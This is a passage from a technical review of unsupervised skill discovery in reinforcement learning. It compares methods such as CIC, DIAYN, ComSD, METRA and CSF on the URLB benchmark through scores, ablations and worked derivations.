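Scores for agents learning from images changed far more, mainly because of a switch to a different kind of agent. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) replaced DrQ-v2 with Dreamer, an agent built around a world model. The world model is a network that compresses each image into a short code and predicts how the code will change after each action. Dreamer trains its policy largely on sequences that the world model generates, so it needs fewer steps in the actual environment.

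| Agent | Pretraining reward | Score from images |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | None | 17.66% |
| Dreamer | None | 28.16% |
| DrQ-v2 | Disagreement | 39.0% |
| Dreamer | Disagreement, adapted to the world model (Plan2Explore) | 76.59% |
| Dreamer with selective reuse and planning | Latent Bayesian Surprise | 93.59% |

The reward in the last row is knowledge-based. It is high when a new observation greatly changes the world model's estimate of the current state. The planner generates many action sequences, uses the model to predict their returns, and concentrates on those with the highest predictions.

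Rajeswar and colleagues normalise their agents' scores by those of a Dreamer agent trained on each task for two million steps, rather than by those of the benchmark's reference agent. This choice hardly affects the conclusion that the benchmark is close to solved for agents that learn from images, because dividing their returns by the original reference scores gives about 95%.

World models also changed the effect of longer pretraining. With DrQ-v2, only the knowledge-based family improved with longer pretraining, and only slightly, whereas all three families improved overall with Dreamer. In further runs with the full method, longer pretraining continued to help in many cases up to about four million steps, and scores mostly held steady after that. Unsupervised pretraining therefore does not inevitably lead to the decline that Laskin and colleagues observed, which depends on what the agent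 learns and how much of it the agent can reuse.

The ranking of methods on each body also changed. Data-based and knowledge-based rewards worked better on Walker and Quadruped, while competence-based rewards and purely random actions worked better on Jaco. In the re-run from states, Jaco was the only body on which all three competence-based methods did worse than the agent without pretraining. Jaco gives a reward only when the hand is near the target, and Rajeswar and colleagues observed that exploration policies often move the arm far from its starting position, and usually far from the target too. A randomly moving arm stays closer and finds the reward sooner.

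The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark tested this explanation by changing the size of the rewarded area. The smaller the area, the more an agent gained by discarding its pretrained policy and starting with a random one. This is direct evidence that a behaviour learned in pretraining can get in the way of a later task.

Rajeswar and colleagues also tested which of the pretrained networks were worth keeping. Keeping the world model gave the largest improvement. Keeping the critic made results systematically worse, as one would expect, since it had learned to predict a different reward. Keeping the policy helped slightly on Walker and a great deal on Quadruped, but made results worse on Jaco. Their final method always keeps the world model, always discards the critic, and keeps the policy only for Walker and Quadruped, the two bodies with legs.

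Pretraining in this study thus helped mostly by teaching agents how their body moves, which is useful for any task with that body. Learning a repertoire of behaviours helped less, and how much it helped depended on the task. But the agents' knowledge of movement was incomplete. In one test, Rajeswar and colleagues gave the agent a predictor of the task reward and let it plan with the pretrained model, without fine-tuning. It did better than an agent without pretraining, but still performed poorly overall.

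The authors note that one limitation of the benchmark favours their approach. The environment is almost identical during pretraining and the later task, so a model learned in pretraining remains correct. They tested the effect of changing the environment by delaying the robot's responses, adding noise to its actions and altering the length of its legs. Pretraining still helped, but much less when the changes were severe. They argue that the field now needs benchmarks in which the environment changes between pretraining and the task.

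### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Progress has been slower for agents that learn from states, but competence-based methods have gone from trailing the other families to leading them. Contrastive intrinsic control (CIC), a competence-based method from 2022, outscored all eight of the original methods, and the best recent scores come from methods that also learn skills.

Xiao and colleagues reward each skill for visiting states that the other skills rarely visit, and add a bonus for states that are new to the skill itself. Their method's interquartile mean is 77.37%, compared with 75.19% for CIC, 67.74% for APT and 61.01% for METRA in the same set of runs. The lead of about two points over CIC is too small to establish that the new method is better, given how much baseline scores vary between papers. The gap between these methods and APS, which scored 43.61%, is much more reliable.

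*AMPED* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a somewhat higher result. Its method combines a reward for exploration, made from an entropy estimate and RND, with a reward for keeping skills distinct. Each reward produces a gradient, the direction in which training would change the policy's weights to earn more of that reward. The two gradients conflicted for more than 99.9% of the samples on Walker and Quadruped, and for about 78% on Jaco. AMPED removes the conflicting part of one gradient before adding the two. The conflict gives some support to the worry that DIAYN's objective does not encourage breadth, because in practice making skills easier to tell apart competes with making them cover more ground.

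AMPED's interquartile mean was 15.02% above CIC's and 9.73% above APT's. Based on the published scores for the twelve tasks, its returns average about 0.80 of the reference when the agent also learns which skill to use at each step. That appears to be the highest result so far from state inputs, but it is still well short of solving the benchmark.

Cho and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without RND, total returns fell by 21.1% on Walker and 16.2% on Quadruped. Without the reward for distinct skills, they fell by only 5.7% and 2.4%. On Jaco, removing RND made almost no difference, while removing the reward for distinct skills lowered returns by 16.5%. Returns vary a lot between seeds, so the smaller effects may be noise. But on the two bodies with legs, the gain over older skill-learning methods seems to come more from exploration than from more distinguishable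 skills.

Data-based methods have also improved. *SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025) maximises the entropy of the states that the current policy visits, instead of the entropy of all past experience, by correcting for the difference between the stored data and what that policy would do. Its single policy had the highest or close to the highest entropy on all three bodies. After fine-tuning, it beat every data-based and knowledge-based method tested, but it did not beat CIC. The comparison used networks with 256 units per layer instead of the original benchmark's 1,024, so the absolute scores may not carry over.

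Comparisons between papers are also difficult because their rankings can conflict. On the same twelve tasks, Cho and colleagues rank APT above CIC, while Xiao and colleagues rank CIC clearly above APT. In the main comparison by Cho and colleagues, the agent switches to another random skill every 50 steps during fine-tuning. This doesn't hurt APT, which has only one policy, but an agent whose skills differ widely may keep interrupting a useful behaviour. The rule for using the skills can therefore affect the ranking as much as the skills do.

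Some of the newest studies have changed the benchmark. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) replace Jaco with two other bodies, Cheetah and Hopper. They report the probability that their method beats each competitor on a randomly chosen task, which cannot be converted into a normalised score. Their pretraining also uses simulated human labels derived from the rewards of the later tasks, so it gives the agent information about those tasks in advance.

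*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds Cheetah to the three original bodies, for 16 tasks in all, and tests image-based agents on them without fine-tuning. The agents learn from data already collected by four of the 2021 methods (RND, APT, ProtoRL and APS), so the skills that APS learned matter only through the variety of the data they produced.

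### What the scores can show about surplus skills

Unused skills do not affect a fine-tuning score, so an agent with four good skills can score the same on all four tasks as an agent with those four skills and twelve more.

RND, APT and ProtoRL each learn a single policy rather than a set of skills, yet they lead the re-run of the original eight methods. A method can therefore score well on this benchmark without learning multiple skills, and a low score does not show that a method learned only a few.

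METRA, which aims for wide coverage, is an example of the second case. Xiao and colleagues report that it gets a return of 200 on Quadruped Walk, slightly below the 229 for no pretraining. The ability to travel to many different places would matter if the tasks were to reach those places. None of the four Quadruped tasks requires that, so much of the ability may be surplus on this benchmark.

The tasks for each body also overlap. A Walker has to stay upright to stand, walk or run, and an agent without pretraining reaches 91% of the reference on Stand. Jaco's four tasks differ only in where the target is. The twelve tasks therefore test considerably fewer than twelve unrelated abilities, and each agent is tested on only four of them.

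Cho and colleagues came closest to measuring surplus when they pretrained AMPED with different numbers of skills. They found that 16 skills gave the best results on Quadruped and Jaco, while 16 and 32 were about equally good on Walker. The additional skills may have been distinct but of no use for the tasks, which would make them surplus, or they may have been near-copies of the first 16. Cho and colleagues point out that a small set may already cover the environment, and that their objective only approximates mutual information, so asking for more skills does not guarantee more diversity. The task scores alone cannot decide between these explanations, but measuring how different the 32 skills were from one another would help.

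The benchmark is more informative about whether unneeded skills hurt later learning. DIAYN on Jaco and SMM on Quadruped do much worse than an agent with no pretraining, whereas we would expect them to do at least as well if unneeded skills simply went unused. Some of what these agents learned, either in the skills or in the critic that came with them, made the later tasks harder to learn within 100,000 steps.

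## Why early skill learning fell behind, and what contrastive intrinsic control changed

After two million steps of learning skills, the competence-based agents in the 2021 benchmark did worse on average than an agent with no pretraining. In *Contrastive Intrinsic Control for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) attribute this to how those agents estimated mutual information and consider the objective itself sound. Their alternative, contrastive intrinsic control (CIC), outscored all eight original methods. Whether this counts as a success for skill learning depends on which part of CIC produced the improvement.

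### Small skill sets and frozen poses

One proposed reason early skill learning fell behind is that the agents had too few skills. DIAYN had 16 in the benchmark, and APS's skill vector had 10 numbers. DADS, a related method that rewards skills for having predictable consequences, used between two and five. If a body can do more things than the agent has skills, one skill has to stand for several behaviours, and choosing its z doesn't determine which one the agent performs. Laskin (2022), in *Unsupervised skill discovery with contrastive intrinsic control*, attributes the small skill sets to the discriminators, which were ordinary classifiers or regression models and needed an exponential number of varied examples to be accurate.

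Early skill learning also fell behind because most of its methods don't directly encourage the agent to behave in varied ways. They use the form H(z) − H(z|s), so four skills on neighbouring grid cells score as well as four in the corners. The other form, H(s) − H(s|z), explicitly includes the variety of states, but Laskin and colleagues concede in an appendix that four skills can settle on neighbouring cells under either form. Any advantage of the second form must therefore come from how a method estimates its terms.

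On a robot, a pose is the equivalent of a neighbouring cell. Laskin and colleagues found that DIAYN's skills on Walker and Quadruped left the robots stuck in fixed positions after pretraining. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) reports that Walker agents without a task reward or an explicit diversity term settled into static behaviours resembling yoga exercises. *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) also reports that DIAYN learned to pose.

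A robot can earn a high DIAYN reward by holding a pose, such as one leg in the air, because the discriminator receives the same recognisable state at every step. A walking robot passes through many postures, some of which may also occur in another skill's gait, so it probably earns less until the discriminator has learned to separate them. Once every pose is recognisable, moving earns the agent no extra reward. If a Walker learned sixteen poses, at most one or two would be useful for its tasks, which are Stand, Walk, Run and Flip.

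### The hopper experiment

These poses are hard to reconcile with the original DIAYN paper, in which Eysenbach and colleagues reported that agents learned to walk and jump without any task reward, and that in several standard environments one of the skills solved the task. Laskin and colleagues attribute the difference to a rule about when episodes end.

Laskin and colleagues pretrained agents on two versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In the version from OpenAI Gym, whose environments Eysenbach and colleagues had used, an episode ends when the robot loses its balance. In the version from DeepMind Control, on which the 2021 benchmark builds, every episode lasts 1,000 steps. One agent used DIAYN, another used ICM, and a third received a fixed reward of 1 at every step. None received the task reward, but the researchers recorded how much each would have earned.

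In Gym, DIAYN earned more than ICM, and the agent given a constant reward earned the most. In DeepMind Control, DIAYN and the constant-reward agent earned almost nothing, and ICM earned more.

An agent can learn to balance from a constant reward of 1 per step if falling ends the episode. A robot that falls after 20 steps collects 20, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, these totals become about 18 and 100. If every episode instead lasts 1,000 steps, all behaviours collect the same reward and the agent has nothing to learn from.

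DIAYN benefits from the rule in the same way. Its reward is positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance, so each further step the robot stays upright adds to the return. The rule also removes most of the easy poses. Because falling ends the episode, the robot can't make its sixteen skills recognisable by lying on the floor in different positions, and the skills have to differ while it is upright. The designers of the Gym environment ended episodes at a fall because they considered falling bad, so pretraining there was never entirely free of the task.

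Laskin gives a slightly different explanation, that ending episodes early leaves few enough possible behaviours for an old-style discriminator to handle. This may well be part of it. But the constant-reward agent has no discriminator and still did best, which is more direct evidence for the leak.

The Gym scores are also a weaker measure of hopping than they seem. Gym's Hopper task gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot stays up, plus a reward for forward speed, so a robot that only stands collects about 1,000. That was roughly the highest score in the Gym half of the experiment, and Laskin and colleagues confirm that the constant-reward agent had learned to stand and balance.

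ICM had only slight success in DeepMind Control, where the best reward any of the three agents reached was 3, out of a possible 1,000 per episode. *ComSD* (Liu, Chen and Zhao, 2023) later found that even after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, DIAYN scored 3 on the forward-hopping task and CIC scored 59. The experiment is therefore better evidence that DIAYN depended on Gym's version of Hopper than that ICM could do well without it. The two versions also differ in their task rewards, so switching off the rule within Gym and running DIAYN again would have been a cleaner test.

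Earlier claims of emergent skills should be re-examined where episodes ended when the agent fell. For example, *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity* (2020) set the reward to zero in Gym's Hopper and Walker and trained a group of policies only to differ from one another. Hopping and walking still emerged, which the paper took as a sign that diversity is a strong signal for learning interesting skills. The paper describes changing only the reward, so episodes presumably still ended at a fall. A comparison with a constant reward would show how much ending episodes at a fall contributed to the result.

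The leak does not explain all of the DIAYN paper's results. Gym's half-cheetah robot learned to run in both directions and do flips, even though its episodes continue after it falls over. Its body is also low and stable and hardly needs to balance, so DIAYN can evidently produce movement when movement is easy.

### How contrastive intrinsic control works

A skill in CIC is a list of 64 numbers, each drawn at random between 0 and 1 and redrawn every 50 steps during pretraining. Any such list could produce its own behaviour, so the agent has far more than 64 possible skills. The designer no longer sets the number of skills, and how many of them lead to different behaviours depends on training.

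CIC looks at transitions instead of single states. A transition τ = (s, s′) is a state together with the one that follows it. One network encodes transitions and another encodes skills, and a score measures how well the two match:

f(τ, z) = cos(g₁(τ), g₂(z)) / T,

where g₁ and g₂ are the two encoders, the cosine is 1 if their outputs point in the same direction, and the temperature T controls how much small differences count.

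The encoders train on a matching exercise. From a batch of N transitions, each with the skill that produced it, they have to work out which transition belongs to which skill. For the i-th pair, the contrastive loss is

−log [ exp f(τᵢ, zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(τⱼ, zᵢ) ].

Suppose the batch has four transitions and T is 0.5. If the matching transition has a cosine of 0.9 with the skill and the other three have 0.1, the fraction in the brackets is 0.62, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Training raises it further by bringing matching pairs closer and pushing the others apart. In practice the batch has 1,024 transitions, so the encoders must make fine distinctions to do well.

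The policy's reward uses the nearest-neighbour estimate of entropy from APT, measured in the space that this exercise has shaped:

r(τ) = (1/k) Σⱼ log ‖h(τ) − h(τⱼ)‖,

where h(τ) is the encoded transition and the sum runs over its k nearest neighbours. Frozen poses do badly under this reward. A motionless robot produces almost the same transition again and again, so each one has close neighbours and earns little.

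The reward does not include the skill z, so it does not directly penalize the agent when two skills produce the same movement. Skills influence the reward only through the encoder, which helps determine which transitions count as far apart.

### The scores, and two tasks that DIAYN still wins

With states as input, CIC reached an interquartile mean of 0.77 across the twelve benchmark tasks, compared with 0.65 for APT and ProtoRL and 0.43 for APS. CIC had the highest average return on nine tasks and was the only method to beat the unpretrained agent on every task.

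The other three tasks are all on Quadruped. APT beats CIC on Jump, Stand and Walk. DIAYN scores 660 on Jump and 851 on Stand, compared with 595 and 761 for CIC, but this lead may not be real, since the averages have margins of error of 42 to 54 points. When Liu and colleagues compared the methods again, DIAYN led by only 13 points on Jump and 6 on Stand.

Still, an agent whose skills are static poses has performed about as well as one whose skills involve a lot of movement. This is not very surprising for Stand, since an upright pose is most of the task. That pose may also be a good starting point for learning to jump.

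The length of the skill vector also matters. Laskin and colleagues tried lengths from 4 to 128 and measured the task reward that randomly chosen skills earned without fine-tuning. A length of 64 worked best, and below about ten, CIC did no better than methods such as DIAYN. This supports the complaint about small skill sets, although a longer vector may help because it gives the encoder a harder training task, not because it gives the policy more skills.

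### Removing the parts of the method

Maximising mutual information requires a reward with two terms, one for the variety of transitions and one for how well the skill predicts them. CIC's reward includes only the first. Laskin and colleagues compared it with three versions that add a second term, using normalised scores after fine-tuning on the eight Walker and Quadruped tasks, with five random seeds.

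| Reward during pretraining | Walker | Quadruped | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Entropy and the discriminator's uncertainty | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Entropy and the similarity of skill and transition | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Entropy and the discriminator | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| APS, for comparison | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The contrastive discriminator used here can handle 64-dimensional skills, so adding it should have helped if weak discriminators had been the main problem. On Walker, the version with this discriminator does far better than APS, as that diagnosis predicts. On Quadruped, the same version does no better than APS, and removing the discriminator from the reward raises the score from 0.45 to 0.76.

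Laskin and colleagues suspect that the two-term rewards scored lower because nobody had balanced the terms carefully. The entropy estimate has an arbitrary scale, so one term can easily outweigh the other. The earliest version of the method, the conference submission *CIC* (2022), gives this some support. Its reward included the discriminator, with weights chosen separately for each body. On Walker and Quadruped the weights made the two terms about equal in size, and on Jaco the reward was the discriminator alone. That version beat APS by 91% and ProtoRL by 26%, compared with 79% and 18% for the final one. The baselines may have changed between versions, but an agent rewarded for recognisable skills can clearly score high if someone tunes the reward.

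The submission justifies the choice for Jaco by arguing that the arm is fixed to a table and can't fall, so even random movement is meaningful. The tabulated comparison leaves out Jaco, the only body on which a discriminator alone had been enough. AMPED's results are consistent with this, since removing the reward for distinct skills reduced its performance far more on Jaco than on the bodies with legs.

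The ranking of the other rewards is also less certain than it looks in the table. In *CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a preprint from early that year, the same comparison with three seeds gave 0.78 for entropy alone and 0.77 for entropy with the discriminator's uncertainty. The discriminator's poor result on Quadruped is more reliable because it appears in both versions.

In a second test, Laskin and colleagues removed whole components. They pretrained Quadruped agents with three seeds and tracked the reward the agents would have earned on Stand during pretraining. The policy collapsed when they kept the entropy reward but dropped the contrastive training of the encoder, and also when they kept the contrastive training but used the discriminator as the only reward. With both the entropy reward and contrastive training, the agents earned a substantial reward.

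An entropy reward can work without an encoder trained on skills. APT uses an entropy reward with an encoder trained without them, and after fine-tuning it scores 872 on Quadruped Stand, the highest of all nine methods. The collapse shows only that this agent needed its encoder to learn something useful. An inverse model like ICM's might have done as well on the Quadruped.

### Competence-based or data-based?

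Laskin concludes that "there is nothing wrong with the competence-based objective" and that what matters is how well a method approximates it. On this reading, CIC vindicates skill learning. It started from mutual information and replaced the existing estimates, which had weaknesses, and competence-based methods moved from last place to first. CIC's encoder does train on a bound for the mutual information between skills and transitions, and the agent finishes pretraining with a policy that takes the skill z as an input.

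Later work gives the general claim some independent support. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) examines METRA, which was designed as an alternative to mutual information, and finds that it still closely resembles mutual-information skill learning. The paper also develops a mutual-information method that matches METRA's performance, so using that objective does not necessarily lead to poor results.

The other reading is that CIC did well because of its data-based reward, with help from features that skills had shaped. Laskin and colleagues come close to this in the preprint, where they call CIC "effectively a skill-conditioned APT agent with a contrastive discriminator". Yang and colleagues list CIC as a data-based method because the policy's reward is an entropy estimate and the contrastive part only updates the representation.

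The second reading describes the reward more accurately. CIC rewards the policy only for entropy, so the reward itself would allow every skill to wander over the whole environment. Laskin and colleagues suggest that the encoder prevents this indirectly by placing similar behaviours close together, so that only new ones earn much reward. They may be right, but their experiments do not test this separately.

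Laskin and colleagues also doubt that an accurate estimate of mutual information is the right goal. They point to work on learning from images, where loose estimates do well because of the choice of network and the form of the estimate. This is a reasonable defence of CIC, but if the estimate does not have to be accurate, a good score is not strong evidence that maximising mutual information was what helped.

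Comparing CIC with APT suggests how much CIC's skill-related parts might help. From the published returns, CIC averages 0.82 on Walker against APT's 0.73, 0.74 on the Jaco arm against 0.45, and 0.73 on Quadruped against 0.78, so most of the gain is on the arm and there is a small loss on Quadruped. But CIC also differs from APT in its encoder, its use of transitions, and its skill input, which it can set when a task arrives. Testing an APT agent with CIC's encoder and no skill input would separate the benefit of the features from the benefit of having skills. Without that comparison, CIC is good evidence that features learned from skills help, but weaker evidence that the skills themselves do.

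### Whether the skills can be told apart

Yang and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional maze, with ten skills per method and twenty trajectories per skill. The skills from DIAYN and DADS were easy to tell apart but never reached the far side. CIC's skills covered the whole maze, but their paths were mixed together. This matched the estimates, in which CIC had the highest state entropy and much lower mutual information than the other methods.

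They attribute the mixing to the reward. The encoder places transitions from one skill close together, so a transition's nearest neighbours often come from the same skill. The reward pushes these neighbours apart, which spreads each skill out and raises H(s|z). The test is somewhat unfair to CIC because it replaces the 64 continuous numbers with ten discrete options, and Laskin and colleagues had already warned that the method does poorly with a small skill space.

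Yang and colleagues' own method, behaviour contrastive learning (BeCL), is designed to achieve both coverage and distinct skills. It compares states with other states instead of with skills. Two states from the same skill form a matching pair, and the policy's reward is high when a state resembles its match more than it resembles states from other skills. This makes each skill consistent and pushes different skills into different regions. In the maze, BeCL's skills spread over separate areas, and adding skills extended the coverage, whereas DIAYN's and DADS's skills stayed in a narrow region however many there were.

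On the benchmark, however, BeCL's interquartile mean was 75.38% and CIC's was 75.18%. If CIC's skills are as mixed on the robots as in the maze, making skills more distinct barely improved performance after fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues directly measured how active eleven Walker skills from each method were, using the average distance between a visited state and its nearest neighbours. APS's skills scored between 0 and 2 and were nearly motionless poses, even though its reward includes an entropy term. CIC's skills scored between 7 and 10, and all of them tended towards flipping.

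Laskin and colleagues describe CIC's skills more favourably. They acknowledge that most are chaotic, but they isolated balancing, walking and flipping by fixing particular skill vectors. Both accounts can be true, since eleven samples from a 64-dimensional space could easily miss the calmer skills. Two skills with the same activity score may also move the agent differently, because the score measures only the amount of movement. But if a user has to search for the few vectors that produce walking, many of the other skills are probably near-copies of each other.

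Liu and colleagues' method, ComSD, restores the missing term to the reward and varies its weight from skill to skill. On Walker, the first number in the skill vector sets the weight. At 0 the agent gets only the entropy reward, as in CIC, and as the number rises towards 1 the agent gets more reward for making its skill recognisable. The skills range in activity from 0 to 10 and include lying down, holding postures and flipping. When all skills shared one fixed weight, static postures reappeared, which is consistent with the discriminator's poor result in Laskin and colleagues' comparison.

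How much the wider range of skills helps depends on the test. After fine-tuning on sixteen tasks across four bodies, ComSD had the higher average on eight and CIC on the other eight. In a second test, Liu and colleagues froze the skills and trained a controller to switch between them, and ComSD finished ahead on all sixteen tasks. CIC started well but hardly improved, while APS started below CIC and ended above it, apparently because a controller can do more with varied skills than with many versions of one skill.

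When fine-tuning ComSD, Liu and colleagues always start from a skill whose first number is 0, which was trained with only the entropy reward. The agent never uses its calmer skills in that test, so they are surplus by the definition used here, but they are no longer surplus when a controller can switch between skills.

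## Rewarding skills for travelling far

BeCL and ComSD try to balance distinct skills against wide coverage. Other work changes what counts as a difference between skills. On the hundred-cell grid, mutual information gives the same score to four skills that stop beside the start as to four that walk to the corners. If the score also depended on how far apart the skills end up, the four that walk to the corners would score higher.

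### From LSD and CSD to METRA

Seohong Park and co-authors developed three methods of this kind: LSD (Lipschitz-constrained skill discovery, 2022), CSD (controllability-aware skill discovery, 2023) and METRA (metric-aware abstraction, 2023). According to *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025), all three train an encoder φ that turns a state into a vector with as many dimensions as the skill vector z. The agent earns reward when the encoded state moves in the direction of z. All three also require that two states be no further apart after encoding than they are under some chosen distance d.

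The methods differ in their choice of d. LSD uses the straight-line distance between the numbers that describe two states. This encourages a robot to travel, because its position can change far more than its joint angles. CSD rescales the distance to give more weight to changes that are hard for the agent to make. Neither choice suits camera images, because straight-line distance compares their brightness pixel by pixel, so a flickering lamp may count as a bigger change than a walk across the room.

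METRA uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. This number is the same whether the agent receives joint angles or images.

### METRA's objective, step by step

Mutual information compares p(s,z), how often a state and a skill occur together, with p(s)p(z), how often they would occur together if they were independent. It depends only on the ratio of the two, so the distance between states has no effect. METRA uses the Wasserstein dependency measure, which compares the same two distributions by their Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it moves. Skills that end far apart require more work and so score higher.

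Finding the least work directly is impractical, so in *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine simplify the problem in four steps:

1. A duality theorem turns the problem into a search for a score function f(s,z). The Wasserstein distance equals the largest possible gap between the average of f over actual pairs and its average over shuffled pairs, provided that f changes no faster than the distance does.
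2. They write the score as φ(s) · ψ(z), with one function for states and one for skills.
3. They consider only the last state of an episode and split its encoding into the changes made at each step.
4. They replace ψ(z) with z itself and draw z from a distribution whose average is zero, which makes the average over shuffled pairs zero as well.

What remains is a reward for each step,

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

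with the condition that ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 whenever s and s′ are one step apart. The reward is large if the encoded state moves far in the direction of z, zero if it moves sideways, and negative if it moves backwards. Limiting single steps is enough to limit all distances, because ten steps of length 1 or less cannot cover more than 10. Without the limit, the encoder could raise the reward by multiplying all its outputs by a million.

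Training alternates between the encoder and the policy, updating each to increase the same sum. A penalty with a self-adjusting weight is meant to keep the encoder within its limit.

The encoder outputs only a few numbers, so it does best when they represent whatever takes the most steps to change. The Ant robot can bend a leg in a few steps but needs many more to cross the floor. With two numbers, the encoder learned the robot's position on the floor, and it did the same for a humanoid robot seen only through a camera. Park, Rybkin and Levine liken this to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which it varies most, and prove the two equivalent under strong simplifying assumptions.

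### A walk along a corridor

Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a long corridor and can take ten steps. It has two skills, z = +1 and z = −1, which take it in opposite directions. The encoder can output the robot's position, since one step changes it by at most 1. The table gives the undiscounted reward for one episode, assuming DIAYN's discriminator is as accurate as possible.

| What each skill does | DIAYN | METRA |
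|---|---|---|
| Takes one step outwards, then stands still | 6.93 | 1 |
| Takes ten steps outwards | 6.93 | 10 |
| Takes five steps outwards and five back | 6.24 | 0 |

After the first step, the discriminator can identify the skill with certainty, so the DIAYN agent receives a reward of log 2, or 0.69, at every step, whether or not it keeps walking. The METRA agent receives a reward of 1 for each further step outwards. The longer walk raises the Wasserstein measure, averaged over the two skills, from 1 to 10, but leaves the mutual information between the skill and the final state at 0.69 nats.

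In the last row, the rewards for walking out and back cancel. Over a whole episode, METRA's reward adds up to (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z, where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last, so the total depends only on the net movement. This suits travelling, but any behaviour that returns the robot to its starting state earns no total reward.

The encoder's distances are also the same in both directions, while temporal distances may not be. If a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs fifty to climb back, the encoder can place the two states at most 1 apart. The climb then earns no more reward than one step along the corridor. Park, Rybkin and Levine acknowledge this limitation but expect it to matter little in their tests, where the robots can undo most movements about as quickly as they make them.

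### How much ground METRA covers

METRA reports tests in five simulated environments. For the Ant and the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane, the agent received states of 29 and 18 numbers. For a Quadruped, a Humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen, it received images of 64 by 64 pixels. Episodes did not end when a robot fell, so the leak that helped DIAYN on Gym's Hopper cannot explain the results.

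They compared METRA with eleven earlier methods in three groups:

- four skill-learning methods: DIAYN, DADS, CIC and LSD
- six exploration methods: ICM, RND, Disagreement, APT, Latent Bayesian Surprise and APS, which they treat as a hybrid
- one goal-reaching method, LEXA, which explores with a disagreement reward and trains a separate policy to reach goals.

Coverage for the skill-learning methods was measured by running 48 random skills once each and counting the one-by-one-unit squares of floor the robot entered. For the half-cheetah, the measure was the number of intervals it entered along a line, and for the kitchen, it was how many of six tasks, such as opening the microwave, the arm completed by chance. METRA had the best coverage in most environments over eight random seeds. LSD also learned to travel from states, but not from images. METRA was the only method whose Quadruped and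 Humanoid learned to move around from images.

METRA covered more than the exploration methods in most environments, even though their test was easier and counted every square entered at any time in training. The exploration methods did reasonably well in the kitchen but did not fully explore the floor with the Ant or the Humanoid. Park, Rybkin and Levine attribute this to the nearly endless combinations of joint angles and speeds, which let an agent keep finding new states while it stays in one place.

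Three features of the experiments favoured METRA. First, the comparison with exploration methods gave each method the same computing time but not the same amount of experience. METRA makes only one network update for every sixteen steps on the image-based Quadruped and Humanoid, so it can collect a lot of experience in that time. Second, the floor under these two robots had a colour gradient that let the agent see where it was. Third, the experiments measured coverage by counting the squares of floor visited, which is almost exactly what a two-number encoder learns to represent. The results are strong evidence that METRA makes robots travel, but weaker evidence that it makes them capable in other ways.

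Short pretraining may also help explain METRA's modest score on the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which allows only two million steps. A later comparison of METRA-style skills on state-based robots used policies pretrained for 64 million steps.

### Was mutual information the problem?

That later comparison comes from *Can a MISL Fly?*, in which Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues agree that METRA works well but argue that the Wasserstein distance is not the reason.

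They first find that METRA does not enforce its own limit on the encoder. The limit should hold for every pair of neighbouring states, but METRA uses a single penalty weight for all of them, so it only restricts the average. After 20 million steps with the Ant, the average squared length of an encoded step was 0.9884, close to the limit of 1, but some individual steps exceeded it. METRA therefore does not guarantee that distances after encoding stay below temporal distances, which the theory requires.

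With the limit holding only on average, the encoder's objective closely approximates a familiar contrastive one:

average of (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z − average of log E[exp((φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z′)],

where z is the skill that produced the step, z′ is a randomly drawn skill and E is the average over such draws. The first part pulls each encoded step towards its own skill, and the second pushes it away from the others. Together they form a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions. When Zheng and colleagues trained METRA's encoder on this bound instead, the Ant covered as much ground as before.

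METRA, however, uses only the first part to reward the policy. In the corridor, with skills +1 and −1, the second part would subtract log cosh x from the reward for an encoded step of length x in the right direction. A step of length 1 would then earn 0.57 instead of 1, and a step of length 3 would earn 0.69 instead of 3. With both parts, the reward can never exceed log 2, which is also the most information that a transition can carry about which of two skills is running.

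In this corridor, the robot would be rewarded for continuing to walk even under the capped reward. The effect was much more serious on the Ant, where the agent failed to discover skills when the reward included the second part. Zheng and colleagues describe the reward without that part as a lower bound on an information bottleneck, which is the mutual information between transitions and skills minus the information that the encoded step carries about the transition.

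Their own method, contrastive successor features (CSF), trains the encoder on the contrastive bound and the policy on only the first part of that bound. Its critic predicts the discounted sum of future encoded steps as a vector. The dot product of that vector and z gives the expected return for a skill, much as successor features in APS give the expected return for a task. CSF matched METRA's coverage in four of six environments, did much better with a robot arm that pushes objects around a bin, and did worse on the Quadruped.

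The form of the score also mattered. CSF scores a match by multiplying the change in the encoding by z. Coverage collapsed when a single network that takes both states, or either of two other similarity formulas, replaced this product. All of these scores could be used in a bound on mutual information, so the bound alone does not explain why CSF works.

The claim that mutual information was the problem is therefore partly right. Mutual information still fails as a reward for the policy, at least on the Ant, and METRA and CSF both succeed by rewarding something else. However, it works well for training the encoder, where the Wasserstein distance is unnecessary. CIC has a similar split between encoder and policy. These results give some support to Laskin's view that the competence-based objective is sound, but the best-performing methods do not use the full objective to train behaviour.

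Neither METRA nor CSF is a general solution. Both are sensitive to the length of the skill vector, CSF more so, and the best length varies. For the Humanoid, METRA used a vector of two numbers and CSF used one of eight. Neither method gave stable results in a game with five rooms joined by corridors, where the layout changes between episodes and the agent sees only part of it.
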